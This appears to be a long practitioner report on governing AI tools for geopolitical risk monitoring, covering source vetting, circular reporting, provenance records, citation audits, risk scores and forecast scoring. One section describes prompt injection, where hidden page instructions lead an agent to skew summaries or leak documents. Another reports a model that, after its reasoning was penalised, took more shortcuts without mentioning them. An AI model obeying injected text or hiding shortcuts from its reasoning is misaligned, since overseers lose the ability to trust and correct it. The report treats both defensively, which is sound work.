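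Investigators didn't know at first who was responsible. By 4 December US officials were "quite confident" that the hackers had links to China, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), although Beijing routinely denies such accusations. It remains unclear when the intrusion happened, what information the hackers obtained and how significant the breach was. The public accounts describe exposed information and a disruption, so the case isn't evidence that anyone planted or altered reports.

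A system full of public articles can still be worth attacking. In *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026), Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress says that analysts' searches reveal intelligence priorities and blind spots, and that such systems are hard to secure because they have to stay open to the public internet. A company's searches can be revealing too. If a mining company learned that a copper buyer had searched for news of one of its mines forty times in a week, it could guess how much the buyer depended on that mine and raise the price.

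A company should therefore keep its requirements, source list and search logs confidential, and patch the tool quickly. Confidentiality conflicts somewhat with testing, which requires a long record of what the tool collected and dropped. Moving older logs to separate storage that only testers can read reduces the risk, but is slightly less convenient.

### Source lists that somebody maintains

The simplest defence against planted material is a list of sources from which the tool may collect. Each entry needs an owner and the dates of the last and next reviews. It also needs the exact web address and any official social media accounts, because an impostor can copy a name and a logo. If a post or video carries a listed outlet's name, the tool should look for the same story on the outlet's own site before attributing it to the outlet, a check that would have caught the *Le Point* video.

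The list should also record who controls each outlet and which subjects it covers well. NPR identified state-linked sites by checking their addresses against several databases, including the State Media Monitor and lists from the French government and the Finnish company CheckFirst. A risk team can do the same, but it shouldn't delete every match, because a government's own outlet is often the best source for what that government wants people to believe. The entry can let the tool use such an outlet as evidence of official positions but not as confirmation of disputed events.

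Reviewing 600 sources twice a year, at ten minutes per source, would take one person about five working weeks. Skipping the reviews is risky because outlets change owners, hackers take over accounts, and a newspaper's abandoned web address may pass to someone else. Reviewing the sources behind recent alerts first is a reasonable way to save time.

### Twelve articles, two origins

Circular reporting happens when outlets repeat one claim until it seems independently confirmed. It can be unintentional. For example, a newspaper credits a radio station, a news agency rewrites the newspaper's story, and a foreign site translates the agency's version without crediting anyone.

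Suppose the copper buyer's tool finds twelve articles in one afternoon that report a blockade of the railway from the mine to the coast. An analyst traces each article back to the earliest source they can find.

| Articles | Number | How the analyst traced them | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juliaca radio station | 1 | Its reporter describes the scene and took the photographs | Radio reporter |
| Regional newspaper | 1 | Credits the radio station | Radio reporter |
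| News agency | 1 | Credits the newspaper | Radio reporter |
| National and foreign outlets | 5 | Repeat the agency's wording, one of them in translation | Radio reporter |
| Unfamiliar news site | 1 | Embeds an unsigned social media post | Unsigned post |
| Other unfamiliar sites | 3 | Repeat the first site's misspelling of the mine's name | Unsigned post |

The twelve articles have two origins, and the buyer knows of only one that was at the scene. There may be only one origin, because the post could be based on the radio report. Showing "12 sources" on the screen would greatly overstate the evidence.

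The tool should count origins separately for each claim. Suppose the last four articles also allege that soldiers shot five miners. The radio reporter doesn't mention any shooting, so that claim has one anonymous origin, however many sites carry it. The tool should show the blockade and the shooting separately, each with its number of origins.

A sensible rule would be to call an event confirmed only when two origins could each have known about it without relying on the other, and the team has already reviewed at least one of them. A call to the railway company could provide the second origin for the blockade. So could the buyer's manager in Peru, but only if the manager had seen the trains standing still or spoken to someone who had, rather than just read about it in the newspaper.

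Software that removes duplicates will catch the articles that copy the agency word for word, but may miss the translation. A model can do much of the remaining work by comparing credit lines, quotations, photographs, publication times and shared mistakes. An analyst then has to check the result, since outlets often leave out the credit. If that takes ten minutes per event, a team has time to check anything about to trigger an alert or enter a leader's brief, but not everything on the dashboard.

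### Limiting what an agent can do after reading a page

Attackers can also plant instructions in a web page for the AI model that reads it, which is known as prompt injection. The text may be invisible to a person but still reach the model. Because the model receives both its owner's instructions and the page's contents as text, it can follow the page's instructions as if they were its owner's. In a risk tool, this could lead the model to score a false story highly or leave a competing report out of a summary. An agent that can do more than read could cause greater harm, since it might send internal documents to an outsider.

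It helps to tell the model to ignore instructions in the pages it reads and to filter out suspicious text, but neither measure is dependable, and a filter may also remove genuine articles about hacking. Designers should assume that some hidden instruction will eventually work and limit the damage it could do.

The main precaution is to keep the agent that reads untrusted pages away from anything valuable. That agent shouldn't be able to read the company's internal files, send messages, approve sources, change requirements or add to what the tool remembers about its reader. It can fill in a fixed form with the event, place, date and supporting quotation, and an ordinary program can check that the quotation appears on the page. Another agent can then work from the forms without opening the page. The forms can still contain false claims or instructions carried over from the page, so the second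 agent also needs limits, and a person should approve anything it sends outside the company.

These limits remove some of the features that make agents attractive. The copper buyer might want one agent to read about the blockade, look up the affected shipments and email the suppliers. But an agent that can do all of this can also leak the shipment data if a page misleads it. Splitting the work makes the tool slower and more expensive to build. Restricting the agent to approved web addresses is safer still, but the agent can't follow a link from a newspaper to an unlisted radio station.

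### New sources and the channel that reports first

A radio station may be the only outlet at a blockade for several hours. If the station isn't on the source list, a tool restricted to that list will show nothing about the blockade until a listed newspaper or agency picks up the story. The same restriction keeps out an unfamiliar site that has invented a shooting, and loosening it lets in both the station and the site.

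As a compromise, the tool can quarantine a new source by holding its reports in a separate queue for an analyst. The reports can't trigger an automatic alert or count towards confirmation until somebody has checked who runs the source, whether it has a history, and how much of its material appeared elsewhere first. That last check would count against the Pravda network, which copies everything. It could also count unfairly against a small local station that mostly rereads agency news but sends its own reporter to marches, so a person should decide whether to release a source from quarantine.

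A quarantine for new sources is useful only if someone reviews the reports it holds. During a crisis, new channels can appear within hours, and a review that normally takes a month would delay their reports until they were no longer useful. The analyst on duty therefore needs authority to release a single report without approving the whole source. The released report should carry a label such as "one origin, unconfirmed" in its first line, rather than in the sixth paragraph, where Meta AI put its warning about the soldiers in France.

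How much confirmation the buyer needs depends on what it plans to do. One unconfirmed radio report is enough to justify a phone call to the local manager, which does little harm if the report is false, but not to justify buying a month's copper elsewhere at a higher price. A team that requires the same level of proof for both will either make the call too late or buy the copper too early.

Adding good local sources before a crisis makes it easier to choose between delaying accurate reports and letting false ones through. If Wack's finding applies, it also makes planted stories less likely to succeed, because the tool has reliable reports to compare them with. After each serious event, the team can record when the first accurate local report appeared, when the tool showed it, and how many false reports the quarantine stopped in that time. If accurate reports from Peru are regularly delayed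 by six hours while the quarantine stops almost no fakes, the rules for Peru are too strict.

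## Tracing a statement on the dashboard back to its evidence

A report from an honest source can pass every filter and still reach the reader with a different meaning. Suppose the Juliaca radio station reports that the miners blocking the railway will vote on Friday whether to continue. A reading agent notes "blockade until Friday". A writing agent then puts in the copper buyer's brief that the railway will reopen on Friday, and links to the station's page. The link works and the page is about the blockade, but the station never said the railway would reopen. A buyer who books a Saturday train because of that sentence will want to know where it came from.

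### What the record has to hold

A provenance record is a stored account of the sources, steps, model versions and people behind a statement. It should let an outsider reconstruct how the radio report became the sentence in the brief, without help from the analyst or the vendor.

| Part of the record | What to store | The railway example |
|---|---|---|
| Source and capture | Outlet, exact address, times of publication and collection | Radio station's page, published 07:40, collected 08:05 |
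| Saved copy | The page as the tool received it | Spanish text and two photographs |
| Translation | Original passage, translated passage, software version | "Will vote on Friday on whether to continue" |
| Agent steps | Input, output, model version, prompt, queries and time of each step | The note "blockade until Friday" |
| Rejected items | What else the tool considered, and which step dropped it | A newspaper report that union leaders want to continue, dropped as a duplicate |
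| Human edits | Old and new wording, editor, reason | An analyst cut "according to local radio" to save space |
| Release | Final text, approver, recipients, time, later corrections | Sent to the head of purchasing at 10:30 |

The saved copy matters because the station may rewrite its page that afternoon. Analysts also need to see the rejected items, because evidence looks stronger when competing items are hidden. An analyst who read the newspaper report would have learned that a reopening on Friday was unlikely.

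The record has to keep each step's output as well as its settings, since a model's answers vary between runs and suppliers withdraw old versions. A tool that collects 10,000 items a day, at about 10 kilobytes of text each, adds roughly 37 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Photographs and the agents' own inputs add more, but storage is still likely to cost less than people's time.

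### Citations, logs and full records

Many products offer a citation, and some also keep a log. Both are useful, but neither would explain the sentence about the railway.

| | What it contains | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation | A pointer to a source | Which page the reader should check | That the page supports the statement, or that the model used it |
| Log | A timed list of steps | That the tool fetched the page at 08:05 and then called a certain model | That the evidence supports the statement |
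| Full record | Copies, steps, rejected items, edits, and links from statements to evidence | Where the wording changed, and who approved it | That the source was right, or why the model chose those words |

Even a full record contains links of different strengths. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes between links that the software recorded as it ran, links that a person or a model judged afterwards, and links that the agent reported itself. The software can record that the writing agent received the note "blockade until Friday". A person or a model then has to judge whether that note supports the statement "the railway will reopen on Friday". A citation written by a model is self-reported, which the survey ranks as the weakest kind of link. A record should label each link by kind, so that an auditor doesn't mistake a model's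 claim for something the software recorded.

Information can also influence which stories an assistant selects without being evidence that they are true. A stored note that the buyer worries about railways might lead the assistant to pick the blockade story, but the note is not evidence that a blockade exists.

Wang and colleagues found little sign that existing systems protect their records against later changes. Without that protection, the customer has to trust whoever holds the record, which is a problem if the vendor holds it and the vendor made the mistake. The customer can take its own copy on the day of release. If that isn't possible, it can keep a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file, which will no longer match if anyone alters the file. Either arrangement depends on audit rights in the contract.

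### Sourcing rules from US intelligence

US intelligence agencies follow public rules on sourcing that a company could borrow. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206, January 2015) requires analysts to add a citation whenever a judgement, an estimate or a level of confidence depends on a source. The citation identifies who produced the information, its title and date, and how to retrieve it. It should lead to the most original suitable source, so a brief about the blockade should cite the radio station even if the analyst first read the story from a news agency.

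The directive also requires a short description of anything that affects a source's quality, such as bias or age. It strongly encourages a summary of the whole set of sources, including which ones conflict. If a source can change or disappear, the agency must keep a record of it for at least a year. For a product with a stated time horizon, the agency must keep the source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. When a crisis leaves no time for full sourcing, the agency can release the product first but must reissue it with the sources within 30 days. This exception would suit a risk team too, although 30 days is a long time for a copper buyer to wait for the sources behind an alert.

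A companion standard for open-source material, Intelligence Community Standard 206-01, took effect on 2 December 2024. It replaced a 2017 version that wasn't public, according to Federal News Network. The new one is unclassified, so companies can use it. It introduced rules on citing AI. Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source analysts, explains that an analyst must describe an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed. The model version, prompt and settings all matter because changing any of them can change the result. Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces an example from the standard that includes the platform's name and the whole prompt.

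Under the standard, when a commercial data provider isn't the original source, the citation should also identify who created the data and what the provider changed. "Source: our risk platform" would therefore not be an acceptable citation for the blockade.

Both documents were still the latest versions in July 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists' index *Intelligence Community Directives*. They may change, since a notice on ODNI's *Policies* page in March said the community's policies were under review.

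These rules don't bind companies, and they leave two gaps for anyone governing an AI tool. First, the published example has one prompt, whereas a brief from an agentic workflow may depend on dozens. That is too many for an endnote, so the citation has to point to a record. Second, the directive doesn't require analysts to list the items they rejected. It instructs them to avoid exhaustive lists of sources and bars them from adding references only to show how widely they searched. That is sensible when the people who wrote the document can answer questions about their search, but with a tool, the record may be the only place where an auditor can find out what was rejected.

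### The PROV model and its limits

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV in 2013 as a standard way to store such records. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) explains its three basic classes. An entity is a piece of data, an activity is a process, and an agent is a person or piece of software responsible for an activity. The radio station's page is an entity. Translation is an activity that used the page and generated a second entity, the English text. The translation software is the agent responsible for that activity. The analyst who later edits the brief is also an agent, because PROV doesn't limit the term to AI agents.

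*PROV-AGENT* extends the provenance model to workflows with AI agents. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) describes a system that stores each exchange with a language model as an activity that used the prompt and generated the response. The system stores searches and other tool calls in the same form, and links each tool call to any exchange with the language model that took place during it. An auditor can follow these links from the brief back to the page.

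PROV has no standard way to record that a passage supports or contradicts a claim. In the railway example, a valid PROV record would show the note passing to the writing agent, but not that the meaning had changed. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that research agents need links between each claim and its evidence, including evidence that conflicts with it. It proposes judging a system by how many of its claims have such links, whether the links are sound, whether conflicts are visible, and how much effort an audit takes. Audit effort is easy to neglect, but nobody will use a record that takes a day to read for each sentence, even if it satisfies a procurement checklist.

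None of the 26 benchmarks and datasets that Wang and colleagues catalogued evaluates the complete chain from source to output.

### How often AI citations support the claim

Among tools that have been tested, deep research agents are the most similar to a tool that writes briefs. They search the web at length and write reports with citations. Audits in 2025 and 2026 found that these citations often fail, though the failure rates depend heavily on what the auditors counted.

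*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Software matched each sentence to its citation, fetched the cited page and checked whether the link worked. A model then judged whether the page was on the same topic and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page will therefore usually be reassured, even though the page often doesn't support the claim.

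Onweller and colleagues tested two models at different search depths. When they let the models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models were overloaded with information. A buyer shouldn't assume that a "deep" setting produces better-supported statements.

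These figures may be somewhat harsh. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover. The judge also failed any claim it was uncertain about. The researchers, from the consulting firm PwC, calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions. The models tested are no longer the newest, but newer versions weren't reliably better within the study. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet improved.

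Other audits report both higher and lower figures. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) reports citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark that puts it at 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. The same paper found that systems fabricated 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cited. A test of whether sources support a statement can miss these fabrications if it assumes that every cited page exists.

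The lowest rates come from an audit that also counted missing citations. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined reports that three leading open-source systems produced on 20 questions. Among statements that needed a citation, the share with a supporting one was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model.

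A statement can be true even if its citation is missing or wrong. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes instead of the original pages, which is a record-keeping error. TrajectoryKit's failures were more worrying because it repeatedly invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them. A risk team needs to know which kind of failure its tool produces, and it can't learn that from a single percentage supplied by the vendor.

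The evidence on news assistants is less direct, because Suzgun and colleagues scored the chatbots' answers, not whether each citation supported its claim. But their study also shows why a record should include the user's question. Chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of well-formed questions correctly answered only 19% to 70% correctly when a question contained a subtle false detail. The most vulnerable chatbot accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. If an analyst asks why soldiers shot the miners in Juliaca, the answer may present the shooting as fact, and a reader who sees only the answer can't tell that the claim came from the question.

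*Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes an agent that New York Times reporters use to search a large release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it 4,500 questions, and at least 20 of its reports had contributed to published articles. The newspaper told its reporters not to trust the agent's statistics, to treat its reports as fallible, to check findings against the cited documents, and to add original reporting. These rules are sensible, and an intelligence team could adopt them. They would work less well for an executive who questions the tool directly between meetings and has no time to open the documents.

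### Why asking the model isn't enough

If the copper buyer asked the tool why it predicted that the railway would reopen, it would probably give a fluent answer. But the model generates that answer too, and the answer may not describe what produced the original sentence. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it didn't use, or use information from its memory without including it in the answer.

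The reasoning that many models write before they answer has the same weakness. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This single accident shows that written reasoning can come to look cleaner without a matching improvement in behaviour, though it doesn't show how often other models leave things out. Google gives the case as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A vendor that trained a model to give explanations its customers liked could run into the same problem.

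The explanation is still worth storing, labelled as the model's own account, because it may suggest where to look. To find out whether the radio report influenced the sentence, an engineer can remove it from the writing agent's input and run the step again. Since answers vary, the engineer needs to run each version several times. If "the railway will reopen on Friday" appears in nine of ten runs with the report and none of ten without it, the report clearly influenced the sentence. The report still doesn't support the sentence, because the station reported only a vote.

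### How small losses add up

Suppose a statement passes through six hand-offs, from the web page to the saved text, then to the translation, the reading agent's note, the theme summary, the draft and the edited brief. If each hand-off preserves the meaning 97% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, only 0.97⁶, or about 83%, of statements arrive intact. About one statement in six would be wrong, even though each step would be 97% accurate when tested alone. Raising every hand-off to 99% would leave 94% intact.

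In practice, losses vary more between hand-offs. Hirsch and colleagues tested each agent's output against the material it had received, and counted both unsupported content and citation faults as mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the passages copied from a single document had a mistake, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in notes that combined several documents. A single weak hand-off can cause most of the loss. If five hand-offs each keep 99% of statements intact and one keeps 70%, only 67% are still intact at the end.

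But many of those faulty notes never reached the final report. The agent that wrote the notes caused only 14.8% of the report's errors, while the main agent, which assembled the report, caused 84.7%. Testing each agent separately would have led the developers to the wrong agent.

The researchers then tried two simple changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the notes with passages copied from the cited pages, and the other added an instruction not to use information without a citation. Each raised the share of supported statements from about 65% to 70%, with no clear loss of quality. Each figure was uncertain by three to four points, so the true gain could be smaller. Still, passing the original quotation along with every summary takes little effort, and in the railway example it would have given the writing agent the word "vote".

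### Auditing twenty statements

A team can find its weak steps by tracing a small sample of statements each month. It lists the factual statements in last month's briefs, including headlines and map labels, and draws 20 at random. A sentence with two claims counts as two statements. Someone who didn't work on the briefs should trace each statement using only the record, because any step the analyst has to explain from memory is missing from the record.

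The auditor starts with the released sentence and works backwards, checking at each hand-off whether the text that went in supports the text that came out. For the railway sentence, the analyst's cut removed the attribution but didn't change the claim about Friday. The writing agent worked from the reading agent's note, "blockade until Friday", which may seem to support a reopening, so the auditor goes back one more step. The translation mentions only a vote, so the meaning changed when the reading agent wrote its note. The translation is also worth checking against the saved page, in case it was wrong too.

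Hirsch and colleagues sort mistakes into four types: content that the input doesn't support, reliance on input that had no citation, output with no citation, and citations that cover only part of a statement. A risk team also needs categories for lost pages and for sources that share an origin. The following invented results show what an audit might produce.

| Result | Statements | Example | Likely repair |
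|---|---|---|---|
| Traced to adequate evidence | 13 | The blockade began on Tuesday | None |
| Meaning changed at a hand-off | 2 | A vote on Friday became a reopening | Pass the quotation along with the note |
| No support in any input | 1 | A count of 3,000 marchers | Block figures that don't appear in a source |
| Based on an uncited note | 1 | The mine supplies two ports | Bar notes without sources |
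| Citation missing or incomplete | 1 | Two claims, with a source for one | Check citations before release |
| Page changed and no copy saved | 1 | A ministry statement | Save pages on collection |
| Two citations with one origin | 1 | An agency story and a newspaper that copied it | Count origins |

Seven of the 20 statements have a break, but some breaks are more serious than others. The first three could lead someone to act on a claim that is false or unsupported. The statement about the two ports may be true, and nobody can now tell whether the ministry statement was true. The report to management should therefore list the breaks by type and by hand-off, as well as give the total.

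Twenty statements are enough to find common faults but not to measure the error rate precisely. If seven of them have breaks, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 15% to 59%. Even if none do, up to 17% of the month's statements could have one. Pooling samples from several months narrows the range.

In the study by Hirsch and colleagues, human checkers took about ten minutes to compare one sentence with one agent's input. At that speed, tracing 20 statements through six hand-offs would take 20 hours. Many statements will take less time, because some hand-offs only copy text. A model can check the statements first, but the one in that study matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 sentences, so a person should review the statements it passes as well as those it fails.

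### Inspecting a long agent run

Auditors spend part of their time finding the right step. An agent that has worked for hours may have followed several lines of inquiry at once, and its log lists all its steps in the order they happened.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built AdaLens to address this problem, after six months of weekly meetings with three researchers who use agents to analyse data. The researchers had trouble finding intermediate results and working out how one line of analysis had led to another. AdaLens shows an agent's run as a timeline of its plans, findings and summaries. Threads through the timeline show which columns of the data each finding used, and clicking on a finding opens the charts, code and output behind it. The user can also intervene during the run, for example by pausing one line of analysis or telling the agent to examine a finding further.

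People in a user study gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. That high score suggests they found the tool easy to use, but the questionnaire didn't measure whether they caught more of the agent's mistakes. AdaLens also works on tables of data, and a version for news would need something else to connect the steps, perhaps places or sources. An auditor could then follow one thread for the Juliaca radio station and see where the vote disappeared.

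### Should the record be the product?

In July 2026, The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* went further and proposed making the record of the analysis the main product. It argues that a finished assessment is so condensed that it omits the alternatives the analyst considered and the doubts about sources. AI makes it practical to record each judgement as structured data when the analyst forms it, and nobody would revise that entry afterwards. Customers could then search the record or question it through a chat system, and see the latest judgement without waiting for publication.

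Under this proposal, AI collects, sorts and presents information, but people make the judgements. The stated reason is that a model's account of its own reasoning is unreliable. The proposal comes from a group that is building an intelligence team along these lines and acknowledges that it has yet to demonstrate the approach over a long period.

The proposal would have helped with the railway, since the buyer could have opened the sentence and found the vote. But while software can record its own steps with almost no effort, analysts would have to enter their judgements themselves. Recording the reliability and weight of 60 items a day, at two minutes each, would take an analyst two hours. Under that pressure people may enter whatever the form will accept, and their explanations of their own thinking aren't always accurate either. It makes more sense to require these entries only for the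 few judgements that a decision depends on.

Another objection to keeping a full record is confidentiality, since the record reveals what the company searched for, whom it called and which mine it depends on. US agencies face a similar problem, and Directive 206 requires them to keep the fully sourced version on file but lets them modify or remove source details in copies for wider release. A company can likewise store one complete record and give each reader access to only part of it.

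A publisher's licence may also allow a vendor to show an article but not allow the customer to keep a copy for five years. The customer can then store the address, the time, a short quotation and a hash of the page, while the vendor keeps the full text. This is weaker than having a copy because an auditor has to rely on the vendor to produce the page. The auditor can still use the hash to check whether the page has changed.

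The hardest objection to answer is that leaders have very little time. A director with five minutes for the brief won't explore a database of judgements, and one who does may pick out the entries that support a decision already made. The full record is better suited to analysts and auditors. Leaders are probably better served by a short brief in which every important statement links to its evidence and has a concise source note beside it. For the railway, the note could be "one local radio report; miners vote Friday", which would have been enough to stop the buyer booking the train.

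## Checking risk scores and forecasts against events

The copper buyer's dashboard might put Peru's political risk at 62 out of 100 and the chance of a railway closure this month at 15%. Software calculated both numbers, so neither appears in any source. A provenance record can show how the software calculated them, but their accuracy can be checked only against later events.

### What goes into a country score

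Many country risk scores start from news. Software counts or grades the reports about a country, weights each component, and scales the result to a convenient range. New products keep arriving. Rift, which the American firm Redpoint Advisors launched in late October, analyses local data to rate a country's risk of conflict and protest, according to Intelligence Online's *IA prédictive : Redpoint Advisors s'aventure dans l'anticipation des conflits* (2026). Academic indexes of this kind are easier to understand because researchers publish their methods.

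In 2022 the economists Dario Caldara and Matteo Iacoviello published an index of geopolitical risk based on the share of newspaper articles that contain certain combinations of words. *The AI-GPR Index* (Iacoviello and Tong, 2026) replaces the word search with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model scores the intensity of the risk in each of about five million articles published since 1960 in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Chicago Tribune. According to the project's website, also titled *The AI-GPR Index* (2026), each day's index combines the scores of all the articles from that day.

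The change addresses a real fault in word searches, which can't easily tell whether "war" refers to a current conflict or to a retrospective on the Second World War. Iacoviello and Tong point this out in their slides and report fewer false positives with the model, though they call their paper a very preliminary draft. Word searches also miss articles. *A Unifying Framework for Robust and Efficient Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) compared the older index with hand-labelled articles and found that the index substantially underestimated risk because many relevant articles didn't contain the chosen words. A model probably helps there too. Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, found that language models clearly beat word lists on a related index of economic policy uncertainty, though the size of the error still depended on how the researcher set up the model.

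A model that reads articles better doesn't make this a good index for the copper buyer, because a march in Juliaca that three American newspapers ignore can't affect the score. News indices also measure media attention, which can differ a lot from events. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.28 between the older index and a measure built from conflict events, where 1 would mean that the two moved together perfectly. That doesn't prove the news index wrong, since the conflict measure weights countries by the size of their economies and so barely registers the Iraq War. But a buyer needs to know which kind of geopolitical risk a score measures.

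A risk score of 62 can be checked only after someone defines the event it should predict, such as a disruption that delays a shipment by more than two days in the next quarter. Suppose the buyer then collects 100 quarterly country scores above 60 and 100 below, and a disruption follows 30 of the high scores and 10 of the low ones. The score has distinguished between the countries reasonably well. But if predicting trouble wherever there was trouble last quarter works equally well, the buyer is paying for information it already had.

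The test has to use the scores that the dashboard showed at the time. If a vendor recalculates old scores with a newer model, that model's training data may include what happened next. The same problem can arise when a team replays past events. It could also affect the AI-GPR's scores for past decades, though this matters less to a historian than to someone judging forecasts.

### Counts, rates and the map of incidents

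Many tools also let users ask an agent questions that require new figures, such as which region is most dangerous for trucks. The agent writes a database query, which can run without errors but return the answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

*Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems* (Mahmud and Kandogan, July 2026) reports how an agent built on GPT-4o handled 236 analytical requests about finance, staff and public safety. In 153 cases, or 65%, the query ran without error but didn't calculate what the request meant. The shares were 61% and 68% for two sets of requests that other researchers had written.

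One request was for the intersections with the highest fatality rate. The agent ranked them by total deaths, which puts busy intersections at the top even if collisions there are less likely to be fatal. Such faulty calculations made up only about 13% of the failures. In 28%, the agent gave a relative word an arbitrary cut-off, for example by defining "severe" collisions as those with ten or more people injured. In another 26%, it reduced something that develops over time to a single record. An agent making this mistake on a risk desk might list every region with one protest under "sustained unrest".

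The two researchers judged the queries themselves, and GPT-4o is well behind today's models, which would probably do better. But the researchers trace the failures to information missing from the database, such as what an organisation means by "severe". A stronger model would also lack this information unless someone wrote it down.

Confusing counts with rates is especially harmful on a map. Suppose the copper buyer's trucks use three roads in Peru, and the tool shades each road by its number of incidents last year.

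| Road | Truck journeys | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 journeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 15,000 | 30 | 2 |
| Southern | 1,500 | 12 | 8 |
| Mountain | 20 | 1 | 50 |

The northern road is the darkest on the map, but a buyer who moves its cargo to the southern road to avoid it quadruples the risk per journey. The mountain road looks even worse when the tool shows rates, but one incident in 20 journeys is weak evidence, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 249 incidents per 1,000 journeys. The map should therefore show the number of journeys beside the rate. Incident counts are also useful, for example to a manager who needs to know where most incidents happen when deciding where to station a repair crew.

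The number of recorded incidents depends on how many reporters are there to record them. GDELT Cloud's *Atlas GPR*, the documentation for a commercial index, warns that ranking countries by event volume produces a map of media attention. The index instead compares each place with its own normal level, so 180 means 1.8 times as tense as usual. This keeps the United States from ranking first on every list. But Peru at 180 isn't necessarily more dangerous than Mexico at 110, and a vendor that adds ten Peruvian radio stations to its sources could raise Peru's score even in a quiet month.

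### The Iran Conflict Scenario Monitor

A probability is easier to test than a score if somebody keeps the forecasts. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, the St. Gallen Endowment, a Swiss non-profit that specialises in trade policy, built a public tool that estimated how the war would develop. The tool stopped on 3 July, and the Endowment left the record online. The Endowment's *Iran Conflict Scenario Monitor* (2026) describes the tool as a demonstration of method, "not an intelligence product".

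Up to three times a day, the software collected new reports and gave them to fourteen agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude. Each agent applied a different framework, such as Thomas Schelling's theory of bargaining or Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, without seeing the other agents' answers. According to St. Gallen Endowment's *Analytical Perspectives*, one agent was a "red team" that had to argue against the leading scenario.

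St. Gallen Endowment's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the answers became probabilities for eight scenarios, including regional war, stalemate and a negotiated exit. An agent could propose raising or lowering a scenario's probability by one of five fixed amounts, and had to name the mechanism behind the change. The software averaged the fourteen proposals with equal weight and applied the result to the previous probabilities. The eight probabilities usually totalled 93% to 95%, and the remainder was reserved for unlisted outcomes.

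A probability built this way is a running total of past judgements, and the fixed steps limit how fast it can change. On the evening of 7 April, the monitor raised its probability of regional war to 52%, according to its log, St. Gallen Endowment's *The Brief* (2026). Hours later, the United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire.

The forecasts that reached executives appeared in *What your geopolitical briefings are missing* (2026), an article published by the Swiss business school IMD and written by the Endowment's founder and its chief executive. It gave a 42% chance that regional war would be the dominant course of events in four weeks, and a 9% chance that US strikes would stop within a month. It put the chance of an unescorted transit of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf, at 1% within two weeks and 3% within four weeks. The article suggested that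 an operations leader could use the Hormuz figures to trigger plans for other routes. The figures date from 14 March, the fifteenth day of the war, so the two-week period ended on 28 March and the four-week period on 11 April.

### What happened, and how to score it

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

Here p is the probability as a decimal, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

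Nobody can fairly score the 42% probability. The Endowment defines the dominant scenario as the one whose mechanism is the main force shaping the conflict. On 11 April, American and Iranian delegations were meeting in Islamabad under a truce, but a day earlier Kuwait had accused Iran of drone strikes on Kuwaiti oil facilities. Two experts could reasonably disagree about whether that was still a regional war. The monitor's later probabilities can't resolve the disagreement, because that would mean checking the tool against its own output.

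The 9% looks easier to check, but the question didn't specify whether the end of US strikes had to be permanent. The ceasefire came on 7 April, well within the month, and President Trump said he would suspend the bombing, according to CFR's *As a Strait of Hormuz Standoff Grows* (2026). No headline in the monitor's log mentions US strikes on Iran for the rest of April. But strikes resumed in May, and the Endowment's later news tracker records 13 consecutive nights of them in July (St. Gallen Endowment, 2026). On 3 July the monitor still listed the end of US strikes as yet to happen, so the forecast seems to have been about a permanent end.

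The Hormuz forecasts have a worse problem, because ships had already crossed the strait when the agents made their forecasts. AFP's *Mideast war cuts Hormuz strait transit to 77 ships* (2026) gives the count for 1 to 13 March, and a photograph in the Associated Press's *About 90 ships cross the Strait of Hormuz as Iran exports millions* (2026) shows a tanker in Mumbai on 12 March that had carried Saudi crude through the strait. Lloyd's List, a shipping journal, reports 15 more transits between 15 and 17 March. The US Navy's escort operation began only in May, so most of these ships presumably crossed without an escort.

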